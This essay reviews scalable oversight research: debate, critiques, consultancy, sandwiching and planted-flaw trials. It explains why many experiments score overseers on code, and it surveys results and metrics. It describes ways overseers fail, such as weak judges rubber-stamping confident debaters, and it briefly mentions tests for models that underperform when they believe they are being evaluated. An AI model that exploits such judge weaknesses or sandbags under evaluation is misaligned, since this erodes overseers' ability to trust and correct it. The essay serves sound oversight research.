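# Why scalable oversight research so often uses code, and what that choice costs

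## What an oversight experiment needs, and which tasks have been used

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can judge work that they could not reliably check unaided because it is too hard, too long or too plentiful. The problem arises when companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. If a wrong answer looks right to the raters, training reinforces it. As the model becomes more capable, raters are unable to check more of its work.

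Researchers often test ways of helping raters on programming tasks, because running a program is an easy way to check whether a rater judged it correctly. Code is also among the most valuable things that models produce, so a method that improves the oversight of code may also improve coding models, which most safety researchers don't set out to do. Published experiments only partly support the view that code dominates the field, which some people debating this choice take for granted. The reasons relate to what any oversight experiment must contain.

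### One program, one reviewer

Suppose a model has written a few hundred thousand lines of software to handle a hospital's drug orders, and one engineer has to approve it by Friday. That is more code than anyone could read in the time available. The engineer is the *overseer*, the person or weaker model that decides whether a piece of work is acceptable. In debate experiments, the usual word for this role is *judge*.

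A second model could help by reading the program and looking for faults. Leike (2023) used a similar case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from February 2023. The second model identifies an input and the line at which the program then does something its users never intended, and the engineer only has to confirm it. This is a *critique*, a written account of the flaws in an answer that a model produces to help the overseer. Leike, then at OpenAI, relied on the general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, but conceded some exceptions in cryptography. In practice, the engineer can also confirm every bug the second model reports and still know nothing about the bugs it missed. Some bugs show up only under a complicated test case, which somebody then has to check.

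The engineer could judge a *debate* instead of reading a critique. In a debate, two models argue before a judge about whether an answer is right. Here, one model would argue for approving the program and the other against. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery explain in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that a model has reason to tell the truth if its opponent could catch a lie and refute it convincingly.

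The usual comparison for debate is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Experimenters normally make the consultant argue for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half. If the consultant chose its own side, a judge who believed everything would do very well, because today's models mostly choose the right answer. Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on more than 90% of a sample of grade-school maths problems, so a judge who always believed it would score above 90% without overseeing anything. Making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time prevents this, but it also weakens the comparison. A win for debate may mean little more than that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half of the time.

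Sudhir and colleagues prefer to score the advantage that a procedure gives to honesty. Their score is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If an honest model brings the judge to 0.8 and a lying one brings the judge to 0.6, the score is about 0.29, and honesty has the advantage. A score of zero means that lying works just as well. In a small trial with 100 questions, debate scored highest on this measure, and consultancy scored lower than a judge who heard no argument at all. All of these scores require the experimenter to know which answer is true.

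### Knowing the answer in advance

That trusted right answer is the *ground truth*, which the experimenters hide from the overseer and use to score the overseer's verdicts. The cases that matter for oversight research are the ones people cannot judge, and those cases have no ground truth. If neither the engineer nor anyone else can read the hospital software, nobody can tell whether approving it was a mistake, at least until a patient gets the wrong dose. If the researchers can certify the program themselves, they don't need a new oversight method for it.

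In February 2023, Leike told an audience that a test task should meet three requirements. It should come from the real world, so that the experiment measures something real. It should be difficult enough that people need assistance to evaluate it. And it should have some ground truth, or another way to tell whether the assistance helped. A task that meets two of these requirements tends to fail the third. For example, setting economic policy is real and difficult but has no answer key, while long multiplication has an answer key but little importance to almost anyone.

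Leike's way out, which the talk credited to William Saunders, a colleague, was a randomised trial with deliberately altered answers. It runs as follows.

1. Take a request that somebody really made to a model, together with the model's response. Since people use models for this kind of thing, the task is real.
2. Alter the response so that it contains a flaw. (One could also repair an existing flaw, but adding one is usually easier.) A person or a model can do this. The flaw has to be subtle, so if people write the flaws, the experimenters can throw out the ones that other people spot easily.
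3. Show each evaluator either the original or the altered response, never both, and do not reveal which it is. Some evaluators work alone. Others have the help of whatever oversight method is on trial.
4. Ask whether the response is the flawed one or, better, ask the evaluator to find the flaw. Then compare the success rates with and without help.

The ground truth comes from step 2. The experimenters know about the flaw because they put it there, so nobody has to understand the rest of the response. For the hospital software, they could break one dosage calculation and see whether the engineer catches it. But they know only that the altered version is worse than the original, not whether the original was any good.

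A member of Leike's audience raised another problem, that an evaluator might learn to detect the alteration instead of the flaw, since any tampering changes the statistics of a text. Leike agreed and added that if a model wrote the flaw, an assistant that is also a model may simply recognise the sort of text models produce when asked to insert flaws. An overseer with that assistant would do very well in the trial but be no better at finding real mistakes. The remedy is to make planted flaws resemble natural ones, which Leike said could be quite hard. He also conceded that flaws people plant by hand are often not very difficult to find.

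Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 to get the ground truth from experts instead, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design. The design is called *sandwiching* because the researchers look for a task at which the model is more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts. With the model's help, the non-experts try to do the task reliably and match the experts, but they may not use anything that comes from the experts, including the experts' writing. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts mark the result. If it falls short, the researchers revise the method and begin another round. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because in the situation that worries them there will be no experts to mark the result.

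Cotra's illustration was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training data included far more medical research than any clinician had read, along with a lot of outdated and worthless material. People without medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Clinicians would then judge whether they had succeeded. Leike thought sandwiching was a good way to measure progress, but less general than using altered answers, because it only works where there are experts everybody can trust.

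### Summaries, exams and stories

Researchers had already tried planting flaws by the time of Leike's talk. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave buggy code as one reason to study critiques, but they ran their main experiment on summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage from a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a news article. Paid labellers wrote down as many faults in each summary as they could find. Those who saw eight critiques from a model found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone.

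That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a labeller might accept a bad critique as readily as a good one. So Saunders and colleagues also asked people to write summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record what the flaw was. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, give or take five points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they had none, so labellers with help were not just adding bad criticisms. The critiques did help, but labellers who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

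The same researchers ran four synthetic tasks, among them adding six-digit numbers, sorting words into alphabetical order and finding values that satisfy a logical formula. A short program could mark both the answers and the critiques, which provided ground truth without paying labellers. But the tasks were less realistic, since hardly anyone needs help checking that a list is in alphabetical order. Larger models were clearly better at criticising their own summaries, but the pattern was less consistent on the synthetic tasks.

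Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment later in 2022, with answer keys in place of the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for a task that would ordinarily take 15 to 30. They could chat freely with a language model. This deliberately simple form of oversight worked fairly well.

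| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four participants with the model, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

It can be hard to find overseers who know little enough for the experiment. Each task had five participants, and on each task one of them did so well unaided (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) that the experimenters left that person out. This preserved the sandwich design, which requires participants who are worse than the model, but it also made it harder to notice cases in which the model's help was useless. The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which the engineer with the hospital software never will. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On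 the exam questions where the pooled votes reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, 19% of the answers were wrong.

Researchers later used QuALITY to study debate. In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described it as the primary testbed for debate up to that point. It suits debate because it has an answer key and because an experimenter can make anyone a non-expert by withholding the story. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees only the short extracts they choose to quote.

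Results with this set-up improved over two years. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates between people and found no significant gain for the judge, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University hired skilled human debaters, mostly from the university's debate team, and their judges reached 84% accuracy. In the same year, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to debate, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training, according to Bowman's slides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported that human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate between models, 78% after a consultancy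 and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

Khan and colleagues acknowledged that the strong and weak participants in their experiment differed only in access to information, and Kenton and colleagues called this sort of judge "artificially" limited. A model judge who could read the story scored 92.5%, well above its score with any form of debate, so the debaters were partly serving as a search tool. Khan and colleagues also relied on software that checked each quotation against the story. Without it, a debater on the wrong side could have made up a different plot, and the judge would have had no way to find out. The engineer with the hospital software has the opposite problem, being able to see every line but not to take it all in.

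### Mathematics, code and other ways to weaken a judge

Bowman's slides named GPQA as a successor to QuALITY. GPQA consists of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with doctoral-level training. Other specialists in the same subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields struggle even with Google and tens of minutes to work. A careful judge with good resources would therefore still have to rely on the debaters, which is much closer to the real oversight problem. A full demonstration had to wait for better debaters, because in 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered 39% of the questions correctly with a search engine.

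Researchers found other ways to create a gap between judge and debater. The simplest is to use a weaker model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did across nine sets of questions, one of which involved code. Sudhir and colleagues set grade-school maths problems and gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) went back to human judges without expertise in the subject, and measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate instead of inferring a gap from benchmark scores.

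The size of the gap between the judge and the models it oversees can determine which method works better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a procedure in which the two models work step by step towards a shared position. The cooperative procedure did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. An experimenter who tested only one judge could therefore have recommended the wrong method for another, so the size of the gap deserves as much scrutiny as the task.

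Several oversight papers published between 2024 and 2026 used code, in different ways. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested CriticGPT, a critic for model-written code. Engels and colleagues (2025) used four games, including one about backdoors in code, to study how well oversight works as the overseen model gets stronger. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates over solutions to programming contests and over visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They trace debate experiments back to 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei had debaters reveal information to a limited judge trying to classify images.

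### How far code leads

The table lists twelve well-known experiments from 2018 to 2026. It is a selection and not a census.

| Year | Experiment | Task | Source of ground truth | Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving, Christiano and Amodei | Classifying images | Image labels | No |
| 2022 | Saunders and colleagues | Finding flaws in summaries; four synthetic tasks | Planted flaws; automatic checkers | No |
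| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues | Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | Answer key | No |
| 2022 | Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions (MMLU); timed reading (QuALITY) | Answer keys | No |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | Reading comprehension (QuALITY), story hidden | Answer key | No |
| 2023 | Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Reading comprehension (QuALITY), story hidden | Answer key | No |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Reading comprehension (QuALITY), story hidden | Answer key | No |
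| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Nine question sets, from reading and science to logic and images | Answer keys | One set of nine |
| 2024 | McAleese and colleagues | Reviewing model-written code | Inserted bugs | Yes |
| 2025 | Engels and colleagues | Four games: mafia, debate, backdoor code, wargames | Built into each game | One game of four |
| 2025 | Sudhir and colleagues | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Answer key | No |
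| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Contest programs; visual logic puzzles | Test cases; hidden solutions | One task of two |

Code appears in four of the twelve experiments listed here and is the sole task in only one, while QuALITY appears in six. None of the experiments before 2024 used code, even though Saunders and colleagues had mentioned buggy programs as a reason for their work. Four of the six experiments from 2024 onwards used it, usually alongside another task. There is a fair case that oversight research has been moving towards code, but most of the research in this selection is not about code, and this was plainly true of the field's early years too.

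A different selection of experiments would change the numbers, possibly by a lot. Nine of the twelve involve debate, and debate researchers repeatedly used QuALITY, partly to compare results. A list that favoured critiques, or attempts to catch sabotage by coding agents, would probably contain much more code. With only twelve experiments, adding two or three could change which task ranks first.

A longer list would be less likely to change the ground-truth column. In every row, someone had fixed the right answer before the overseer started work, as a label, an answer key, a planted flaw or a set of tests. None of the twelve asks an overseer to judge a research plan or an economic policy proposal, for which nobody has an answer key. The 2022 summaries come closest, and the experimenters had to commission the flaws in them.

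## Why code is cheap to score, and what that has made possible

To make an answer key for a reading test, somebody has to write each question and a few possible answers, then decide which is correct. The key covers only those answers, so a person has to mark any answer a model writes in its own words. With code, a computer can mark new programs using tests the experimenters have already written. A model can produce ten thousand programs overnight, and by morning the experimenters can know which ones pass without having read any.

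Oversight researchers particularly need cheap scoring because every stronger model produces new work that needs labels, and an expert's labels for older answers don't help score the new ones.

### Three ways to get the right answer

The most common way to score code is to run hidden tests, which are checks that the program's author, human or model, did not see. Each test gives the program an input and compares the output with the correct one. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to label the work of coding agents, which are models that explore a codebase, edit it and return a set of changes called a patch. The researchers gave an agent running on GPT-5.4 reported problems from ten open-source Python projects and ran the official tests on its 154 attempts. Of these attempts, 101 failed, and 76 of those left out something the task required.

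One of the failed patches was for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to make a certain kind of search reject any value other than true or false, so it added a check that the value equaled Python's True or False. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still let 1 through. A reviewer could easily miss this, but the official test caught it.

Hidden tests can score any program, whatever its method. But they score the program as a whole and don't locate the fault, so an overseer who rejects a bad program for a poor reason is still scored as correct. They also cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a faulty test produces a faulty label. A single test is much less useful than a good set of them. Guo and colleagues had a model write a test for each patch and kept the test only if the unrepaired software failed it. Rejecting a patch that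 failed its test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time.

Another way is to ask a model what a program will do and then run the program. *CRUXEval* (2024) contains 800 Python functions, each with an input. In one task the model predicts the output, and in the other it is given the output and must find any input that produces it. The experimenters don't need a list of acceptable inputs, because they can run the function on whatever the model proposes. The functions were also easy to produce, since a model wrote the 102,000 candidates.

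In *PyINE*, a 2026 project of the research organisation LawZero, St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues built an oversight experiment on the same idea. They recorded nearly a million program runs, including the values variables took along the way and the branches each program followed. They trained a small model to predict what programs do, then tested how well various overseers could tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. Recording whole runs lets an experimenter check single steps in a model's reasoning, which hidden tests can't do. The researchers also made over 500,000 altered versions of the programs, changing the comments but not the behaviour. They found that overseers that used little compute and had respectable pooled scores could do worse than chance where the comments were misleading.

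Running a program shows what it does, but not what it should do. If the engineer runs the hospital software on a patient's record, the result is the dose the software would order, and somebody still has to know whether that dose is safe. The same limit applies to a more ambitious 2026 proposal, Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, which would express questions about a model's conduct as Python programs and get ground truth "simply by running the program". One of its examples tests whether a model does worse work when it thinks it is being evaluated. The program collects replies with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, has a second model rate them from 0 to 10, and reports whether the average ratings differ by more than 1.5. Running it establishes whether the ratings differed by that much, but not whether the second model rated the replies fairly.

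Experimenters who need to know exactly what an overseer should find can insert a bug, as OpenAI did to test CriticGPT. Guo and colleagues deleted code instead, because with real omissions they couldn't choose what was missing. They took 34 correct patches and removed one necessary piece from each: an import, the body of a function, or a branch that handled a particular case. Missing branches are the hardest to notice because the code still runs. On 15 patches with a missing branch, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of the omissions and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B caught 7%. When the experimenters named the missing piece, both caught all 15. The models could evidently use the information but couldn't find it themselves, and the experimenters could establish this only because they knew what they had deleted.

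Inserting a bug lets researchers check whether the overseer finds it, but somebody still has to check whether any other bugs the overseer reports are real. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a small study of AI code review, had to score those other reports separately. In the same study, two review set-ups seemed to differ in how many planted defects they found (p = 0.019) when 24 results were treated as independent. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for clustering, which allows for the fact that related results tend to succeed or fail together. Because bugs are so easy to insert, an experimenter can collect many related results that provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

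### Scoring a judge on 1,000 programs

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, and hidden tests show that 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. A judge who has not seen the tests reads each program and accepts 400 of them, 300 correct and 100 wrong. The judge therefore rejects 300 correct programs and 300 wrong ones.

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. The judge correctly accepted 300 programs and correctly rejected 300, so its accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%.

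The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts, here 100/400, or 25%.

*Macro-F1* takes a little longer. For the correct programs, precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct (300/400 = 0.75) and recall is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts (300/600 = 0.5). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.6

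The F1 score for the wrong programs comes from the same calculation, applied to the judge's rejections. Half of the 600 rejected programs are wrong, so precision is 0.5. The judge rejects 300 of the 400 wrong programs, so recall is 0.75, and F1 is again 0.6. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, so it is also 0.6.

A judge who accepts everything also has an accuracy of 60%, because all 600 correct programs get the right verdict. But this judge lets through every wrong program, while the careful one stopped three quarters of them. Macro-F1 distinguishes the two judges. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 0.75 for correct programs but zero for wrong ones, because this judge never rejects anything, so the macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.375.

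| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each program | 300 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 60% | 25% | 0.600 | 0.25 |
| Accepts everything | 600 of 600 | 400 of 400 | 60% | 100% | 0.375 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 300 of 600 | 200 of 400 | 50% | 50% | 0.495 | 0 |

The flattery gets worse as models improve, as with the judge who always believed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elasky and colleagues point out that false positives do more damage than false negatives when the verdicts are used as training rewards, because they teach the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a wrongly rejected program only goes unrewarded.

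Macro-F1 has its own weakness. A judge who tosses a coin scores 0.495 and one who accepts everything scores 0.375, though both ignore the program. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite of a study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal with new experiments, reports a reader's objection on this point. If debate only made judges reject more often, macro-F1 could rise without the judges getting better at telling good programs from bad. The researchers replied by recalculating their results with Youden's J, the share of correct programs accepted minus the share of wrong programs accepted. It is zero for any judge who ignores the programs.

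A judge could also catch every defective patch by rejecting everything, so Guo and colleagues always report the share of defective patches caught alongside the share of good patches rejected. In one of their smaller trials, GPT-4.1 received an organised but unchecked summary of what each patch might be missing. It caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

### What the labels cost

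All of these figures require a label for every program. If an expert spent an hour on each, labelling 1,000 programs would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. At $30 an hour, the rate Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid participants in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, it would cost $30,000. If the labels came instead from running ten tests on each program, and each test could run for up to two seconds, the limit in the system Wen and colleagues used, one computer would finish in at most about five and a half hours. Programs from a stronger model would need new labels, and labelling another 1,000 would take another six months of expert work or up to another five and a half hours on the computer.

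Someone has to write the tests, but contest organisers and open-source developers have already written many for their own purposes. Researchers can reuse each set of tests on every later program that attempts the same problem.

Elasky and colleagues estimate that 976 debates about programming problems, with models as both debaters and judge, cost about $58, excluding the cost of generating the original programs and of failed or repeated runs. Scoring those debates with expert labels, at an hour each and $30 an hour, would have cost over $29,000, roughly 500 times as much. Experimenters who want human overseers must still pay them, however the labels are produced. Wen and colleagues, for example, used 177 hours of people's time, worth about $5,300.

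Mathematics problems with a numerical answer are about as easy to mark as code. But Elasky and colleagues left them out of their main experiments at first, because in pilot debates the correctness of the answer did not always reflect the quality of the argument for it. In one debate, the critic accepted the crucial step of the proof without checking it, but the marking scheme still counted the critic as right because the final number was correct. This is less of a problem with code, because the computer runs the same code that the judge is assessing. The researchers added mathematics in June 2026 and got broadly similar results.

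### People repairing programs

Wen and colleagues used hidden tests to study human overseers. They had GPT-4 write programs for programming contest problems, discarded the problems it solved, and drew 30 at random from the rest. They recruited 30 people, mostly college students. Eleven were experts, six of them medallists in national or international informatics olympiads. The other 19 could solve practice problems of medium difficulty but rarely hard ones.

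The participants' job was to repair GPT-4's programs. Sometimes they received the program as GPT-4 had written it, and sometimes a version that a model had split into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. The researchers wanted to learn which ways of splitting a program actually help people, so they defined the assistive value of a split program *A* as

η(*A*) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*A*ₜ) d*t*

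where *A*ₜ is the program after somebody has worked on it for time *t*, eval is the fraction of tests it passes, and *T* is the time allowed. Say a program passes 40% of its tests for 20 minutes, until the participant finds the bug, and then passes all of them for the remaining 40 minutes of an hour. Its assistive value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48, out of a possible 60. Without tests, this measure would require an expert to mark every intermediate version of every program.

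A model learned to criticise, revise and choose between ways of splitting a program. Its examples were five pairs of more and less helpful splits, with participants' comments on what had helped or hindered them. Experts repaired 56.7% of the original programs and 90% of the split ones. Non-experts went from 30% to 63.3%, slightly better than experts did with the original programs. On 30 problems, that is about ten more repaired programs for each group. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach a version that passed 68% of the tests.

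Wen and colleagues concluded that competitive programming is "a good testbed for studying scalable oversight" because it is difficult. Unaided experts spent at least 68 minutes on the programs and still failed to repair over 40% of them. A side experiment gives a better reason to score the repairs themselves rather than ask people what looks helpful. The researchers showed people two ways of splitting a program and asked which would help more, without having them do the repair. People picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing five examples.

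The study bears less clearly on oversight than Wen and colleagues suggest. Participants could submit a program while working on it and see how many hidden tests it passed, which an overseer of uncheckable work could not do. They also knew their task was to fix a program, so they never had to do the main part of an overseer's job, which is deciding whether the work is wrong. Wen and colleagues concede that they did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and that their non-experts were still fairly good programmers. The results do support the claim, on a small sample, that competent people can repair a faulty program more often and faster when a model has divided it up for them.

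### Debate over programs, February to June 2026

Two later studies replaced the human overseers with weaker models, so that the experiments could run without people. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported debates about short Python programming tasks and about ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B.

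In the QuALITY debates, the judge chose between answers that the experimenters had supplied, one of which was always right. Elasky and Nakasako had the debaters write their own answers and choose their own positions, so two debaters could both be right or both be wrong, and the judge could say so. They tested 16 conditions, covering two kinds of task, two model families, one or two proposed answers, and either a single speech or the best of four attempts. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, about the same in four, and better in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw only the proposed answers and no speeches.

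Because every program had a label, the researchers could trace debate's failure to false positives. In the coding debates between two GPT-5 models, the judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when there were no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. The damage was concentrated in rounds where both programs were wrong, in which the judge's verdict was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. An experiment with two fixed answers, one of them correct, couldn't have revealed this failure, because one debater would always be right.

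Three months later, Elasky and Nakasako, now with Goyal, published the study that found a benefit, using a changed protocol. One model, the proposer, writes an answer and argues for it. A critic is free to agree or disagree, and explains why. The judge rules only on the proposer's answer. The study compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer also argues for its own answer but there is no critic, so no model has to defend an answer it assesses as wrong. The researchers also used harder tasks, 976 contest programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and mostly stronger models.

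This form of debate helped in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge. The table gives the macro-F1 that Elasky and colleagues reported for each pairing in June. In the "one critique" column, the judge saw the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement, but no rebuttals.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
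| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Only one of the three successes involved code, and the size of that gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler judge prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers treat the lower figure as the safer estimate.

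Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. In the three successful pairings, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. These figures understate the change because most of the answers were right. In the Qwen coding pairing, about 26% of the programs were wrong, and false positives fell from 16.0% of all verdicts after consultancy to 8.7% after debate. The judge therefore went from accepting roughly 61% of the wrong programs to accepting about 33%. That is still a lot of bad programs, but the February debates had pushed the judge's errors in the other direction.

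According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when reading the answer alone, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate.

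Two of their transcripts illustrate the difference. In one, the contest problem was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program treated a request as impossible only if the sum was less than the number of nodes, *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, so a three-node tree cannot have a sum of three or four. The Qwen judge worked through a case that neither debater had tried and correctly rejected the program, which it had accepted without a critic. In the other debate, the critic pointed out that the program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program had no such special case, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

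The evidence that judges must check for themselves is weaker than the evidence about the critic's ability. Both failures occurred in the same two of the five pairings, so their effects can't be separated. The figures on checking come from one model, Claude Opus, reading the transcripts, and nobody tested its readings against a person's. In the June rewrite, the researchers are also more sceptical about the successful judges. The Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and they write that its behaviour "is likely just rubber stamping". If so, the judge mainly needs a good critic to copy.

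A single critique gave most of the benefit. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, and leaving them out cut the estimated bill for the Qwen coding runs from $58 to $21. One reader of the June version called the set-up "a scaffolded grader", meaning a marker with some extra help, because the critic is allowed to agree. The reader wanted debaters who have to oppose each other, since opposition is supposed to make lying a losing strategy. The objection seems right in terms of debate theory, but it may not matter to someone who only wants more accurate verdicts on programs.

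### How quickly a failure could be explained

The researchers then tested whether debate helped only because it used more computing. They gave the judge two consultants instead of one, and debate still led. They also tested whether the judge was too weak by keeping the Qwen transcripts and replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did well even without a critic. When a reader questioned macro-F1, the researchers could recalculate everything from the verdicts they already had. The Qwen coding result held up on Youden's J and on plain accuracy, where debate led by 7.6 points. With mathematics added, debate helped in five of eight pairings.

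None of this required an expert to grade a program. A negative result appeared in February, an account of when debate works followed in May, and by June the researchers had extended that account and answered an objection to their main measure. Debate research on reading tests, in which people did much of the debating and judging, had its first null results in 2022 and its first clear successes in 2023. Models improved during both periods, so the comparison is loose, but labels that needed no expert made it easier to publish a failure and then find its cause.

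The explanation is incomplete because the researchers changed the protocol, the tasks and the models together between February and May, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the better result. In February they attributed the 90% false-positive rate to credulous judges, but in May they attributed it to mismatches between the tests and the written instructions, which would mean that some programs labelled wrong were correct. Consultancy was scored against the same labels, so the mismatches can explain the gap between debate and consultancy only if debaters defended those correct programs more persuasively than consultants did.

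Part of the speed also came from using models as judges, but models' reactions to a debate don't reliably predict people's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports this difference, and its model judges also differed from each other. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hidden tests make it easy to score a judge's verdicts on code, but a researcher who wants to know how well human overseers would do still has to recruit some.

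## Code as the work that most needs overseeing

Researchers could get an answer key from any task that a computer can mark, but some of them chose code because people already need help overseeing it. The engineer who has to approve the hospital software by Friday already faces the problem that future overseers are expected to face. So do engineers at AI laboratories, where the software awaiting approval may train or test the next model.

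In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) chose code partly because it is "crisp", meaning that it is somewhat easier to tell whether a reported fault is real. They also wanted to reduce bugs in code that people were already using, and they expected programming to become part of safety research. OpenAI's main plan for aligning advanced AI was to build a model that would do much of the research, which would involve writing a lot of code.

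### How much code models write, and who reads it

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). When Anthropic filed to go public, it reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 and that the daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes.

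Nobody has measured how much of the whole industry's code AI writes. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists figures for other companies, from 20–30% at Microsoft to 84% at the financial company Chime, but some companies count new code and others count shipped code or anything written with AI help. These figures suggest that models write much of the world's new code, though it would be a guess to say they write most of it.

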